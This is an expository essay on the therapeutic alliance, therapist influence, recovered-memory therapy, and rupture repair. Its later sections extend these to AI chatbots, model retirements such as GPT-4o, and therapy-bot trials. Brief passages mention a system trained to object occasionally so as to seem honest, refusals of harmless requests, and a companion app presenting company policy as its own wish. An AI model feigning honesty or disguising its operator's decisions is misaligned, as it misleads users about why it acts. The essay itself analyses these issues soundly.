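The studies that took the most frequent measurements of both alliance and symptoms found no effect of the alliance on later symptoms. In one of them, which compared exposure with stress management training, patients receiving exposure improved before they rated the alliance higher. That contradicts the average result from the first seven sessions across many kinds of therapy. Perhaps exposure works well enough that the relationship makes little difference, or an effect of 0.065 is too small to detect in a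 study of about a hundred patients.

If a good alliance keeps people in treatment, it should predict who drops out. But in the 2018 meta-analysis its correlation with dropout was only 0.18, weaker than its correlation with most symptom measures. Nearly all of the dropout figures came from substance use treatment, however, where people leave for many reasons besides the therapist.

### Trying to change the alliance

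An experiment would settle more about causation than any statistical adjustment. However, Flückiger and colleagues (2018) think a direct experiment is impossible, because assigning patients to a bad relationship would be unethical and because an experimenter cannot assign an alliance that two people have to form together.

Researchers can randomly assign something that ought to strengthen the alliance. Van Benthem and colleagues describe an earlier trial with the same young clients, some of whom received a feedback intervention in addition to their usual treatment. After four months, the clients who received feedback had neither better alliances nor better outcomes. Training therapists has not worked reliably either. Coyne and colleagues mention one alliance-focused course that had no significant effect on patients' outcomes, and another after which some therapists became less effective,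 particularly those who had not thought the alliance important beforehand. In the small Swedish trial of therapist workshops, clients' alliance ratings did not rise.

These failures are weaker evidence against a causal role for the alliance than they look. If an intervention does not change the alliance, the trial does not test whether a stronger alliance improves outcomes. If training changes both the relationship and the therapist's technique, a difference in outcome could be due to either.

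A better design could build on the virtual coach for people afraid of heights, whose warm facial expression raised alliance scores while the script stayed the same. A trial that maintained this difference throughout treatment and tracked patients' symptoms would test whether warmth itself helps. It would not test negotiated agreement on goals and tasks, which is harder to vary by itself.

On present evidence, the alliance probably contributes slightly to recovery, and recovery strengthens the alliance. The correlation of 0.278 probably overstates that contribution, because it also reflects clients' optimism, the same person rating both the alliance and the outcome, and gratitude for improvement that had other causes.

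### Why a helpful bond is not proof of good judgement

Even if the alliance does help people recover, it doesn't follow that clients can recognise a trustworthy therapist. Most of the therapists in these studies had been through training, licensing and supervision, which are meant to keep out incompetent and dishonest people, so most of the selection had happened before the client arrived.

Practising therapists differ only modestly in their results. Wampold and Brown (2005), in *Estimating Variability in Outcomes Attributable to Therapists*, analysed 6,146 patients of about 581 therapists and found that roughly 5% of the variation in outcomes was due to the therapist. This may be partly because recovery depends mostly on the patient. But the choice of therapist still matters. In the trial from which Coyne and colleagues took their data, patients matched to a therapist by a measurement-based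 system improved considerably more than patients whom the clinics assigned in the usual way. The range of results is also surely narrower among licensed therapists than among everyone who offers help.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose clients bond just as readily with unsound helpers as with sound ones, so that their judgement is worthless. Those with a strong bond stay for ten sessions and those with a weak bond for six. Each session with a sound helper improves a client's wellbeing by 2 points, and each session with an unsound one worsens it by 2. The average change then depends on who is in the pool:

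| Share of helpers who are sound | Clients with a strong bond | Clients with a weak bond |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +16 | +9.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −12 | −7.2 |

In the first row, which resembles a licensed profession, a strong bond predicts recovery and helps cause it, because the bond makes clients stay and someone else has checked the helpers. The clients' feelings carry no information about the helper. Clients behave identically in all three rows, yet in the last row the same bond harms them. A researcher who saw only the first row might wrongly conclude that clients do well to trust their feelings.

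Statisticians call the underlying problem restriction of range. A sample that contains only a narrow band of some quality cannot show how people respond to the rest of it. The problem cuts both ways, because clients may be better judges than the therapy data suggest. Suppose that among licensed therapists, clients' bonds correlate with trustworthiness at only 0.1, and that trustworthiness varies four times as much among everyone who offers help. The usual correction is:

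correlation in full range = *ru* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Here *r* is the correlation in the narrow group and *u* is how many times wider the full range is. With *r* at 0.1 and *u* at 4, the estimated correlation across the full range is about 0.37, so people who can barely tell a good therapist from a very good one might still notice a fraud. However, the formula assumes that the relationship stays linear outside the narrow group, which may not be true for a skilled fraud. If *r* is zero, the estimate is also zero, however wide the full range is.

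Some evidence is also missing because clients quit early. Baldwin and colleagues could include only clients who had attended at least four sessions, so their figures leave out anyone who felt after one meeting that a therapist was careless and never went back. Such people may have judged well, or they may have left a good therapist with an awkward manner.

To test whether the bond varies with the quality of the helper, researchers would need helpers who range widely in quality. They cannot send depressed people to incompetent therapists. With an AI system, they can make the advice better or worse without changing its tone, and they can do this safely on harmless questions.

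## How therapists influence clients, for good and ill

Therapy changes what clients believe as well as how they feel. A man who arrives thinking he is lazy may leave thinking he is depressed, or that he never got over his parents' divorce. He can seldom check this explanation himself, so he accepts it partly because it came from his therapist.

In *Persuasion and Healing* (1961), the psychiatrist Jerome Frank based his account of therapy on the therapist's influence over the client, and compared therapy with religious healing, placebos and rhetoric. Henderson's *On Persuasion and Healing* lists four features that Frank identified in all therapies: an emotionally charged relationship, a healing setting, a rationale or "myth" that explains the symptoms, and a procedure for resolving them. Frank called the rationale a myth because its believers do not give it up when a treatment fails, not because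 it had to be false. The therapist urges the client to accept the therapist's "assumptive world", roughly a set of basic beliefs about people and their troubles.

### Why a false explanation can help

Frank (1974) argued in *How Psychotherapy Heals* that people seek therapy largely because they are demoralised, meaning they have failed to cope with some problem and feel hopeless, helpless and alone. A therapist who takes an interest and offers a way forward counteracts this, whatever the method. That would explain why studies at the time rarely found one therapy better than another, except for specific phobias. Frank still thought trained therapists generally help more than untrained people do.

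Frank's research group tested whether emotion makes patients easier to influence. Therapists tried to shift patients' attitudes toward ideas that mattered to them, and succeeded more easily while the patients were excited by ether or just afterward. Ether also confuses people, so the group repeated the experiment with inhaled adrenaline and got much the same result. Frank reasoned that distressed people seek relief, and that in therapy they look to the therapist for it.

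The same group repeatedly found that a placebo reduced psychiatric symptoms about as much, on average, as three kinds of psychotherapy did. If belief in a treatment does that much, a mistaken explanation could help a client who believes it. *Social Influence Research in Counseling*, a 1989 review by Heppner and Claiborn, describes three experiments that suggest the same. Counsellors gave people two sessions for procrastination or unpleasant emotions and offered different groups different kinds of explanation for the problem. The explanations worked about equally well. In one experiment, people who received no explanation gained less sense of control over their emotions than those who received one. The treatments were short, and Heppner and Claiborn warn against concluding that content never matters. Still, feeling better after accepting an explanation is weak evidence that it is true.

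### Strong's two stages

In 1968 the psychologist Stanley Strong turned the idea of therapy as influence into a testable model. In the first stage, counsellors get clients to see them as expert, attractive (meaning likeable and similar to the client) and trustworthy. In the second, they use this power to change the client's attitudes and behaviour. The model concerns only how clients see the counsellor, so someone who convincingly faked these qualities could complete both stages.

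Most of the research examined the first stage. Of the 56 studies from 1981 to 1988 that Heppner and Claiborn reviewed, 45 looked at what makes a counsellor seem expert, attractive or trustworthy. Diplomas and flattering introductions helped. Smiling, nodding and leaning forward also helped, and generally made counsellors seem more expert as well as more likeable.

Real clients rated counsellors highly almost regardless of what the counsellor did. In one study, clients' average ratings after a single session were between 71 and 73 on a scale from 12 to 84. In another, a quarter of clients said after the first session that they "weren't quite sure yet" why they had rated the counsellor as they had, yet they also gave very positive ratings. They may have been rating the role of counsellor more than the person in it. One study found that clients thought better of counsellors with doctorates than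 of those still in training, but two others found that the counsellor's experience made no difference.

Clients in actual counselling also barely distinguished trustworthiness from the other two qualities. Their ratings mostly reflected a single impression of a good counsellor, so a high score for trustworthiness may mean only that the client likes the counsellor. By contrast, when 202 people rated films of three famous therapists for *Multidimensional perception of counselor behavior*, their ratings separated the three qualities for Carl Rogers and Fritz Perls, though not for Albert Ellis.

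### Whether seeming trustworthy gives a counsellor power

Therapists who seem expert tend to get better results. In one field study that Heppner and Claiborn describe, clients' ratings of expertness after the first interview accounted for 31% of the variation in counselling outcomes. Ratings of attractiveness and trustworthiness added only 2.8% and 1.3%. The 31% is far above the roughly 8% for the alliance, and later studies suggest it was unusually high. The meta-analysis *Therapist and treatment credibility in treatment outcomes* pooled nine studies with 1,161 clients and found a correlation of 0.35 between the therapist's perceived credibility and outcome, or about 12% of the variation. The credibility of the treatment itself had a correlation of only 0.15 with outcome.

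These correlations have the same weaknesses as those for the alliance. They could also mean that some counsellors really were more expert and that clients noticed. That would reflect well on clients' judgement, but the research on Strong's model measured perceived expertness, not actual expertness.

Expectations seem to depend on perceived expertise too. Prince-Mador, Perron and Charbonneau (1984), in *L'influence interpersonnelle et les gains thérapeutiques escomptés en counselling*, showed 126 psychology students part of a real session and asked how likely they were to book an appointment with the therapist if they needed help. Students who thought her expert were much more willing (a correlation of 0.57). After the researchers accounted for perceived expertise, her attractiveness made no clear difference. In Seewald and Rief's more recent video experiment, however, warmth and competence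 each raised viewers' expectations of therapy, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

Rothmeier and Dixon (1980), in *Trustworthiness and influence*, came closer to testing the second stage. They had 36 male students discuss their motivation to achieve in two 20-minute interviews, with an interviewer who acted either trustworthy or untrustworthy. At the end of each interview, the interviewer tried to change how the student rated his own motivation. The students noticed the difference in trustworthiness, but it had no effect on the interviewer's influence until a week later. Perhaps trust has more effect on how long a change of mind lasts than on whether it happens, though one experiment on 36 students is weak evidence.

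Other experiments varied how good the advice was. They drew on the elaboration likelihood model from social psychology, in which people who are able and motivated to think about a message weigh its arguments, while others go by cues such as who is speaking. In one of these experiments, students listened to recordings of a counsellor. The quality of the counsellor's arguments affected how they responded to the recommendations, but the counsellor's credibility did not. However, a demoralised client in the middle of an upsetting session may be less able to weigh arguments than a student listening to a tape.

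Heppner and Claiborn complained that little of the research on influence was about influence. Of the 56 studies, 37 had no live interview, and participants watched, heard or read material lasting about 12 minutes on average. Scores on the usual questionnaire were so close to the top of the scale that they left little room for differences. Many researchers also kept using Strong's 1968 model, in which the client is fairly passive, after he had revised it. Horvath and Greenberg published the Working Alliance Inventory in the same year and journal as Heppner and Claiborn's review, and research on the counselling relationship moved largely to the alliance. Whether counsellors can lead clients to wrong conclusions as easily as right ones remained mostly untested.

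### Clients who adopt their therapist's values

Therapists may also change what clients think is right or important. In a 1955 study by David Rosenthal, 12 patients took tests of their values before and after therapy, and their therapists took the tests too. The moral values of patients who improved moved closer to their own therapist's, while those of patients who did not improve tended to move further away.

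The finding depends on who decides that a patient has improved. Suppose a therapist prizes independence, and a client who used to consult her parents about everything stops doing so. The therapist may count this as recovery, while her parents may think she has become cold. Her values have moved toward the therapist's, and that counts as improvement only because the therapist is judging by those same values. According to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, Kelly and Strupp found in 1992 that therapists' values affect how they see clients and outcomes.

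*An Examination of the Role of Values in Counselling and Psychotherapy* (Dragan, 1974) reports that independent judges rated the patients in Rosenthal's study. This keeps the therapist's stake in the result from affecting the ratings, but judges from the same profession may share the therapist's idea of health. Dragan points out that every theory of therapy contains a definition of "good adjustment". Measures such as sleep or days at work would be less open to this problem.

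Recovery itself might also change patients' values, without the therapist influencing them. Someone who is no longer depressed may care about friends and work again, and so have values closer to those of most people, including therapists. To rule this out, researchers could check whether patients' values move closer to those of their own therapist than to those of therapists they have never met. Twelve patients are too few for that comparison to show much.

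Later research is mixed. Bascuñán, Martínez and Jiménez-Molina (2023) report that some studies found clients do better when their values resemble the therapist's in certain ways, while others found no significant link between value differences and outcome. *Psychotherapy as an Exercise in Value Conversion* examines films in which Rogers, Ellis and Perls each interview the same woman, Gloria. It concludes that attempts to change a client's values are integral to therapy, but finds less evidence that these attempts succeed.

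Therapists can influence clients' values without meaning to. Rogers was known for following the client's lead, but Charles Truax's analysis of taped sessions suggested that Rogers responded more encouragingly when clients talked about their feelings or spoke well of themselves. Clients could learn from this what to talk about. In an earlier Chilean survey that Bascuñán and colleagues describe, 65% of 141 therapists believed that their values affected the client's therapy, but 87% had rarely or never felt troubled by a conflict between their values and a client's. Clients were more concerned, and 74% of the 120 surveyed thought such conflicts could cause problems.

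### Recovered-memory therapy

In the 1980s and 1990s, some therapists believed that depression, eating disorders and many other problems came from repressed memories of childhood sexual abuse, and that clients had to remember the abuse to recover. They used hypnosis, guided imagery and dream interpretation to bring the memories back.

In *Creating False Memories* (1997), the memory psychologist Elizabeth Loftus describes a church counsellor in Missouri who, in 1992, helped a young woman form apparent memories that her father, a clergyman, had repeatedly raped her as a child and that she had twice become pregnant. A medical examination later showed that she was still a virgin and had never been pregnant. She sued the counsellor and received a $1 million settlement in 1996.

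Such treatment had everything on Frank's list, including a rationale that was almost impossible to disprove. If a client could not remember any abuse, the therapist could take that as a sign of how deeply she had repressed it. The alliance could also have scored well, since client and therapist agreed on the goal of remembering and on the tasks, and the client felt believed. Many of these therapists were probably sincere. A client who judged such a therapist to be honest and caring would have been right, but the therapist would still have led her to a false belief through a mistaken view of how memory works.

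Experiments show that people can remember events that never happened. In *The Formation of False Memories* (1995), Loftus and Pickrell gave 24 people short accounts of real childhood events, supplied by relatives, and an invented account of getting lost in a shopping centre. Six of the 24 came to remember the invented event, fully or in part. Memories recovered in therapy have also been harder to corroborate. In *The Reality of Recovered Memories* (2007), Geraerts, Schooler and colleagues looked for evidence such as a confession or another victim of the same abuser. They found it for 45% of people who had always remembered their abuse and 37% of those whose memories had returned outside therapy, but for none of the 16 people who had recovered memories in therapy.

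Those 16 memories may still be true, because abuse often leaves no evidence. The 37% also suggests that people can go years without thinking of real abuse and then recall it. Researchers still dispute whether this takes a special process of repression or only ordinary forgetting. For *Recall of Childhood Trauma* (1994), Linda Williams interviewed 129 women with hospital records of abuse from 17 years earlier, and 38% did not mention it. Some may have forgotten it, and others may not have wanted to tell an interviewer.

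Critics also doubt that a false memory of getting lost tells us much about false memories of abuse. In *Planting False Childhood Memories* (Pezdek, Finger and Hodge, 1997), 3 of 20 people accepted a false suggestion that they had been lost, but none accepted that a parent had given them an enema. Therapists, though, had months with their clients rather than a couple of interviews. In 1996, a working group of clinicians and memory researchers at the American Psychological Association disagreed about much else but accepted that people can remember long-forgotten abuse and that they can form convincing memories of abuse that never happened. Nobody knows how many recovered memories are of each kind.

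### What safeguards do that the alliance cannot

Therapists can argue that clients come to them to be influenced. Someone who checks the front door thirty times a night wants a therapist to persuade them that once is enough. Trying to stay neutral may not prevent influence either. Dragan notes that clients may adopt the values they imagine a silent counsellor holds. On this view, what matters is that the influence serves the client, and the profession has several ways of trying to ensure that it does.

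Informed consent gives clients information that a good relationship does not, such as what other treatments exist and how strong the evidence is. Clients can use this information best before they are attached to the therapist. But explaining a treatment is also a way of promoting it. According to *How to Strengthen Patients' Meaning Response by an Ethical Informed Consent*, a plausible rationale helps meet the legal and moral requirements of consent, and clients who enthusiastically accept the rationale of cognitive-behavioural therapy tend to do better. The theory of repressed abuse also sounded plausible, so consent would have protected clients treated on that basis only if their therapists had also told them about the evidence against the theory.

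Licensing tests a therapist's knowledge, which clients cannot easily judge. A licensing board can also act on one client's complaint to protect others who have not yet met the therapist. But licensing also narrows the range of helpers whom clients meet.

A supervisor can question a treatment that both client and therapist feel good about. In the Missouri case, a supervisor might have asked what evidence there was besides the client's growing certainty. But supervisors often depend on the therapist's account of the sessions, and a supervisor who shares the therapist's theory is likely to make the same mistake.

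Ethics codes matter most when the client would agree to something harmful. A client who adores a therapist might willingly lend them money or start a sexual relationship with them, and the therapist has a duty to refuse however the client feels. The codes help less when the therapist is honestly mistaken, because a therapist who believes in a harmful treatment will think it promotes the client's welfare.

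Agreed goals are part of the alliance, but a client may feel the same agreement whether the goal was their own idea or the therapist's. Writing the goal down at the start makes it easier to see when the therapy changes direction, as when a client who came to get back to work is still not working a year later and the sessions are about childhood memories. There may be a good reason for the change, but the therapist now has to give it. Real agreement is hard to reach. In a survey of 308 Spanish mental health professionals that Bascuñán and colleagues cite, many had difficulty respecting clients' autonomy and agreeing on goals with them. The researchers thought this might be a remnant of paternalism.

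These safeguards did not prevent recovered-memory therapy, and some of its practitioners were licensed. The therapy declined after lawsuits, critical research and warnings from professional bodies. Much of the pressure came from accused parents. They had no bond with the therapist to bias their judgement, but whether guilty or innocent, they had strong reasons to want the memories dismissed.

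## Ruptures and repair, with therapists and with AI systems

Psychologists call it a rupture when a client and therapist stop agreeing on the goals or tasks of therapy, or when the bond between them comes under strain. Ruptures range from a moment's tension to a complete breakdown. How the therapist responds can show the client something about the therapist's trustworthiness that weeks of pleasant sessions cannot.

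### Withdrawal and confrontation

In a withdrawal rupture, one person moves away from the other or from the work. Schenk, Fürer and colleagues (2020), in *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders*, quote a session with a 16-year-old who has borderline personality disorder. The patient feels bad but answers most questions about it with "I do not know" or a plain no, sometimes followed by silence. Eventually the therapist remarks that they seem stuck and asks whether all the questions feel like pressure.

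In a confrontation rupture, one person moves against the other. A client might say that the breathing exercises are a waste of time and that a therapist who had been listening would know that. In Zilcha-Mano and Muran's view, people who withdraw give up some control to keep the relationship, while those who turn to confrontation risk the relationship to keep some control.

Withdrawal is easy to mistake for harmony because a client who withdraws may go along with a suggestion without agreeing to it. The client who deferred to the therapist's expertise but privately found the thought diary silly was probably already in this kind of rupture.

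Observers find ruptures by watching recorded sessions for known signs. The Rupture Resolution Rating System lists seven signs of withdrawal, seven of confrontation and ten of repair. Clients and therapists can also report on the Post-Session Questionnaire whether there was any tension, misunderstanding or disagreement, and how upset they felt about it. Other researchers look for sudden drops in alliance scores between sessions. Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes* that this method can miss withdrawals and ruptures that the client and therapist repair before the session ends.

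Observers find more ruptures than clients or therapists report. In one study that Schenk and colleagues review, observers found ruptures in almost every session with patients who had various diagnoses. In another, of ten adolescents with borderline personality disorder, observers found at least one rupture in 72% of sessions. These counts depend on how much tension an observer considers a rupture, and researchers disagree about that.

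### How therapists repair a rupture

Høgenhaug, Kongerslev and Kjaersdam Telléus (2024), in *The role of interpersonal coordination dynamics in alliance rupture and repair processes*, use a definition in which a repair is complete once the bond has recovered and the therapist and client are working together again. Sometimes the therapist can repair the rupture quickly by clearing up a misunderstanding or changing the task. At other times the therapist explores what the client needed and was not getting.

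*Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* (Boswell, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) lists the core steps: the therapist invites the client to talk about the problem, explores and accepts the client's experience of it, and takes at least part of the responsibility. For example, the therapist might notice that the client has stopped bringing the thought diary and ask what filling it in is like. The therapist could then accept that it is tedious, admit pushing it too soon, and work out something shorter with the client.

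A more detailed model has nine stages, from acknowledging the rupture, through negotiation and consensus, to a change in the client's usual patterns and then closure. Schenk and colleagues describe a study in which therapists went through more of these stages with three adolescents who recovered than with three who did not, but six patients are too few to show much. In a different sample of adolescents, therapists repaired as large a share of ruptures with patients who later dropped out as with those who stayed.

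### Whether repair improves outcomes

Two meta-analyses found that clients do better when therapists repair ruptures. Safran and co-authors (2011) pooled three studies with 148 clients and found a correlation of 0.24 between repair and outcome. Eubanks and co-authors (2018) pooled 11 studies with 1,314 clients and found a correlation of 0.29. That is about the same as the correlation for the alliance as a whole, and it has the same weakness, since clients who are already improving may be easier to reconcile with.

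In the 2018 analysis, the correlation was 0.13 and not statistically significant when researchers assessed repair early in treatment, but 0.38 when they assessed it over the whole course. Schenk and colleagues find this encouraging, because later sessions may reflect what client and therapist have built together more than what the client brought to treatment. But, as with late ratings of the alliance, the higher correlation may partly reflect how well treatment has already gone.

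If repair causes improvement, teaching therapists to repair ruptures should help their clients. An earlier meta-analysis suggested that this training helps, but Eubanks and co-authors found that it had no significant effect on outcomes. Training was associated with better results in cognitive-behavioural therapy than in psychodynamic therapy. In one trial, therapists trained partway through a 30-session treatment then blamed and directed their patients less, and the patients expressed themselves more openly. Boswell and colleagues add that researchers have little evidence on which repair suits which rupture, so a general course may not teach therapists the right response for a particular client.

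There is even less evidence on the harm that ruptures do. Babl and colleagues published the first meta-analysis of ruptures and outcomes in July 2026. Clients with more or worse ruptures did less well, with a correlation of −0.21, but this figure comes from only four studies with 301 clients. Another 23 studies met all the other criteria but did not report the correlation the analysis needed.

Twelve of the 18 correlations from those four studies came from a single study of 44 young people with borderline personality disorder, and two of the twelve were in the opposite direction. A study of 71 men in a sex offender treatment programme found essentially no link. Babl and colleagues did not examine repair, so their result does not show whether a repaired rupture does any harm. It also does not show that ruptures cause poor results, because clients who are doing badly may have more reason to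 quarrel with their therapists.

### What a disagreement reveals

A therapist with good judgement and one who tells clients what they want to hear behave differently when a client wants something harmful, though they may be equally pleasant otherwise. Suppose a man with panic attacks decides to stop leaving the house. A therapist who objects risks an unpleasant hour and perhaps losing a paying client, so one who mostly wants to keep him has good reason to stay quiet.

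The rule for weighing cues applies here. If 60% of therapists are sound, and 60% of sound therapists would object compared with 20% of the rest, an objection should raise the man's confidence that his therapist is sound from 60% to about 82%. Easy agreement should lower it to about 43%, even if it feels kind. These percentages are invented. The argument is about incentives, and the meta-analyses of repair did not test it.

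A therapist who objects to something a client says shows that they put something above the client's approval, but not that they are right. Some recovered-memory therapists also persisted when clients said they remembered no abuse. The steps of repair could have helped them do so, because a therapist can sympathise with a client's doubts, explain the rationale again and get the client back to work on a bad treatment. The alliance score would recover just as it would after a good repair. So it matters whether the therapist ever changes course when the client has a point.

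### AI errors, refusals and apologies

Older therapy chatbots chose replies from lines clinicians had written, so a misunderstanding usually showed up as an irrelevant answer. A large language model can misunderstand someone and still reply fluently, as Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* Users may feel dismissed without being able to point to any mistake.

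Lee and colleagues adapted 21 ruptures from the manual of the Rupture Resolution Rating System into short chatbot conversations. They gave these to ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Thinking, and asked 22 mental health experts to judge the results. The models matched the intended labels more often than the experts did. This is partly because the conversations contained textbook signs, which the models picked up from the wording of single messages, while the experts considered the whole exchange and allowed for ambiguity. The experts rated the models' repairs as only moderately effective. The models often went straight to solving the problem, where an expert would first have acknowledged the feeling and asked about it. No users took part, so the study does not show how someone would react during a rupture.

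*Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) summarises studies in which blunt refusals lowered users' satisfaction and poor recovery from errors led people to abandon the conversation. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) likens an abrupt refusal to an alliance rupture and argues that designers should treat it as a design failure. A system can refuse more kindly, but refusing a harmful request resembles the therapist's objection, and a trustworthy system would do it even at the risk of losing the user. Refusing a harmless request is an error, but satisfaction scores can fall in both cases.

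In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), Sen and Lee tested how people respond to a chatbot's error. They had 120 people chat with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Drew later corrected the claim for a third of the participants. The others learned of the mistake from a web page or from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

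All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim by about the same amount, but people rated Drew as more trustworthy after a self-correction (5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7) than after a correction from elsewhere (4.8). Ratings of expertise differed by a similar amount. Sen and Lee conclude that chatbots should correct their own mistakes. But they did not measure trust before the error, so the experiment cannot show whether self-correction fully restored it.

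The experiment also shows that people can trust a system more even when it performs no better. Sen and Lee decided at random who would deliver the correction, so Drew was no more accurate in the group that trusted it 0.8 points more. Outside the laboratory, people might be right to respect a system that catches its own mistakes, if such systems tend to make fewer of them. But the study covered one error in one 15-minute session and did not test whether Drew's later answers deserved the trust.

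When a source other than Drew corrected its claims, some people reconsidered its friendliness. One participant decided that Drew had been friendly to hide a wish to lie. Another thought Drew had probably seemed credible only because the conversation was so pleasant. The first conclusion goes too far, but the second is a sensible observation about one's own judgement. A chatbot that corrects itself may keep its credibility partly because users have less reason to ask why they believed it.

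Ashktorab and Buccella (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, compared stock apologies, empathic ones and ones that explained the error. People generally preferred explanations, but they favoured empathy after a biased answer and had no clear preference after a fabricated one. Someone can like an apology without trusting the system again, and can be satisfied by an explanation that is false.

According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a robot's apologies, explanations and promises lose their power to restore trust as its errors accumulate, and a robot that breaks a promise loses more trust than one that used a simpler repair. Sen and Lee cite a study in which showing people that a robot had improved raised trust above its starting level. Trust based on real improvement is closer to being warranted than trust based on an apology.

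### When companies change or withdraw a model

Some of the most painful ruptures come from the company rather than from anything the system says. Replika is an app for creating an AI companion. In *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023), Reuters describes Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker who turned to Replika when he was lonely during the pandemic. His companion, Lily Rose, began as a friend, but the relationship quickly became romantic and then erotic, and continued for three years.

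In early 2023 the company removed erotic role-play. Tong reports that when users suggested it, their companions answered, "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." The reply made a company policy sound like the companion's own wish. Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, said that the company could not yet make an unfiltered experience "really safe for everyone", according to The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*. Users replied that the company's advertisements had promised erotic content. They could not negotiate the decision with their companions, because the company had made it.

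OpenAI's GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update that had made it overly flattering. On August 7 the company replaced it with GPT-5, and during the launch demo asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. In September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had picked.

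*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work. One user complained that GPT-5 deflected blame, ignored emotions and dared to make demands. Many were angry that OpenAI had taken away their choice. One student told its chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The posts are a poor guide to how most users felt, because they came from only 381 accounts and people write for an audience on social media.

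TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026) reports that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, about two weeks later. The company said it had brought the model back because some users needed more time and preferred its warmth. It added that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now reflected their feedback, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure counts free users, who could not choose GPT-4o, it understates the attachment among those who could. Anyone who moved to GPT-5.1 then lost that model on March 11, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI's *Model release notes* show longer notice for later retirements, with 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3.

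Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts up to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, about 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% mentioned that it was irreplaceable. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, so the percentages are approximate.

None of this shows whether the model deserved the trust. OpenAI had said GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, so some users were campaigning for a model that its maker considered worse in that respect. But the company had an interest in the new product, and some users had lost a tool that worked well for them. Users also called the newer models cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of successive GPT models, disputes this in its title. It also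 reports one researcher's warning that people attached to a model may resist its removal. That would be a problem if the model turned out to be unsafe.

### What an AI system's apology costs

Admitting a mistake is embarrassing for a therapist, and the client may hold it against them. A language model can apologize as easily as it produces any other sentence, whether or not it made a mistake, so its apology is weak evidence of what it will do next.

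*From Apology to Action* (2026) examines repair between pairs of AI agents that could apologise, transfer compensation and then choose again whether to cooperate. Compensation often went together with cooperation in GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but across all the models, neither compensation nor cooperative language was reliably followed by cooperation. The agents were dealing with each other and not with people, but the results are a reason to judge a repair by what the system does afterwards.

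A language model also risks little by disagreeing, since it can't lose a fee and doesn't have to sit through an awkward hour. The company that owns it may lose users, so letting the system contradict paying customers is some evidence of the company's priorities. But a company could also train a system to object occasionally to make it seem honest. An objection is useful evidence about a system only if the system objects more often when the user is wrong than when the user is right.

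A repaired relationship also helps predict how later ruptures will go only while the partner stays the same. Therapists retire and treatments end, which can cause a rupture, but the therapist can usually discuss the ending with the client beforehand. A company can change a model overnight without asking its users. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users tried to recreate their companion on another service, according to earlier research that Lai recounts. The companion's personality might survive such a move, but a different model would be producing the answers.

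The woman with the blood pressure tablets could face the same problem without knowing it. If her assistant had once given her bad advice, admitted it and been careful about medicines ever since, she would have some basis for trusting it. If the company then switched to a cheaper model but kept the assistant's name, memories and friendly tone, she would probably go on trusting it, although her trust was based on a different system's record.

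## How people bond with AI systems, and what the scores measure

Researchers usually measure someone's bond with a chatbot by taking the short Working Alliance Inventory and replacing "therapist" with the chatbot's name. The scores come out close to those from human therapy, often within days. People may be forming the same kind of relationship with software, or the questionnaire may give similar scores to different things.

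### Alliance scores for chatbots

Early results came from the companies that make the chatbots. Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, studied users of Woebot, which teaches techniques from cognitive-behavioural therapy. All the researchers worked for Woebot Health. Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, surveyed 1,205 users of Wysa, a similar app, within five days of installing it. Their average therapeutic alliance score was 3.64 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of the researchers worked for Wysa's maker.

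Newer chatbots use large language models to write their own replies. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports a trial of one called Therabot in 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), 106 of them used Therabot and the rest went on a waiting list. Therabot users spent about six hours with it over four weeks, and their symptoms fell more than the waiting-list group's. Their average alliance score was 3.59, which the paper describes as comparable to outpatient psychotherapy. The standard deviation was 1.27, so some users must have felt very little alliance. Dartmouth notes that Michael Heinz and Nicholas Jacobson led the trial of their own software.

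Staff had to step in 15 times over safety concerns, such as users expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The inventory would not detect a bad reply unless the user noticed it. Staff also monitored the chatbot that users were rating, whereas most people chatting to an AI system at home have no such oversight.

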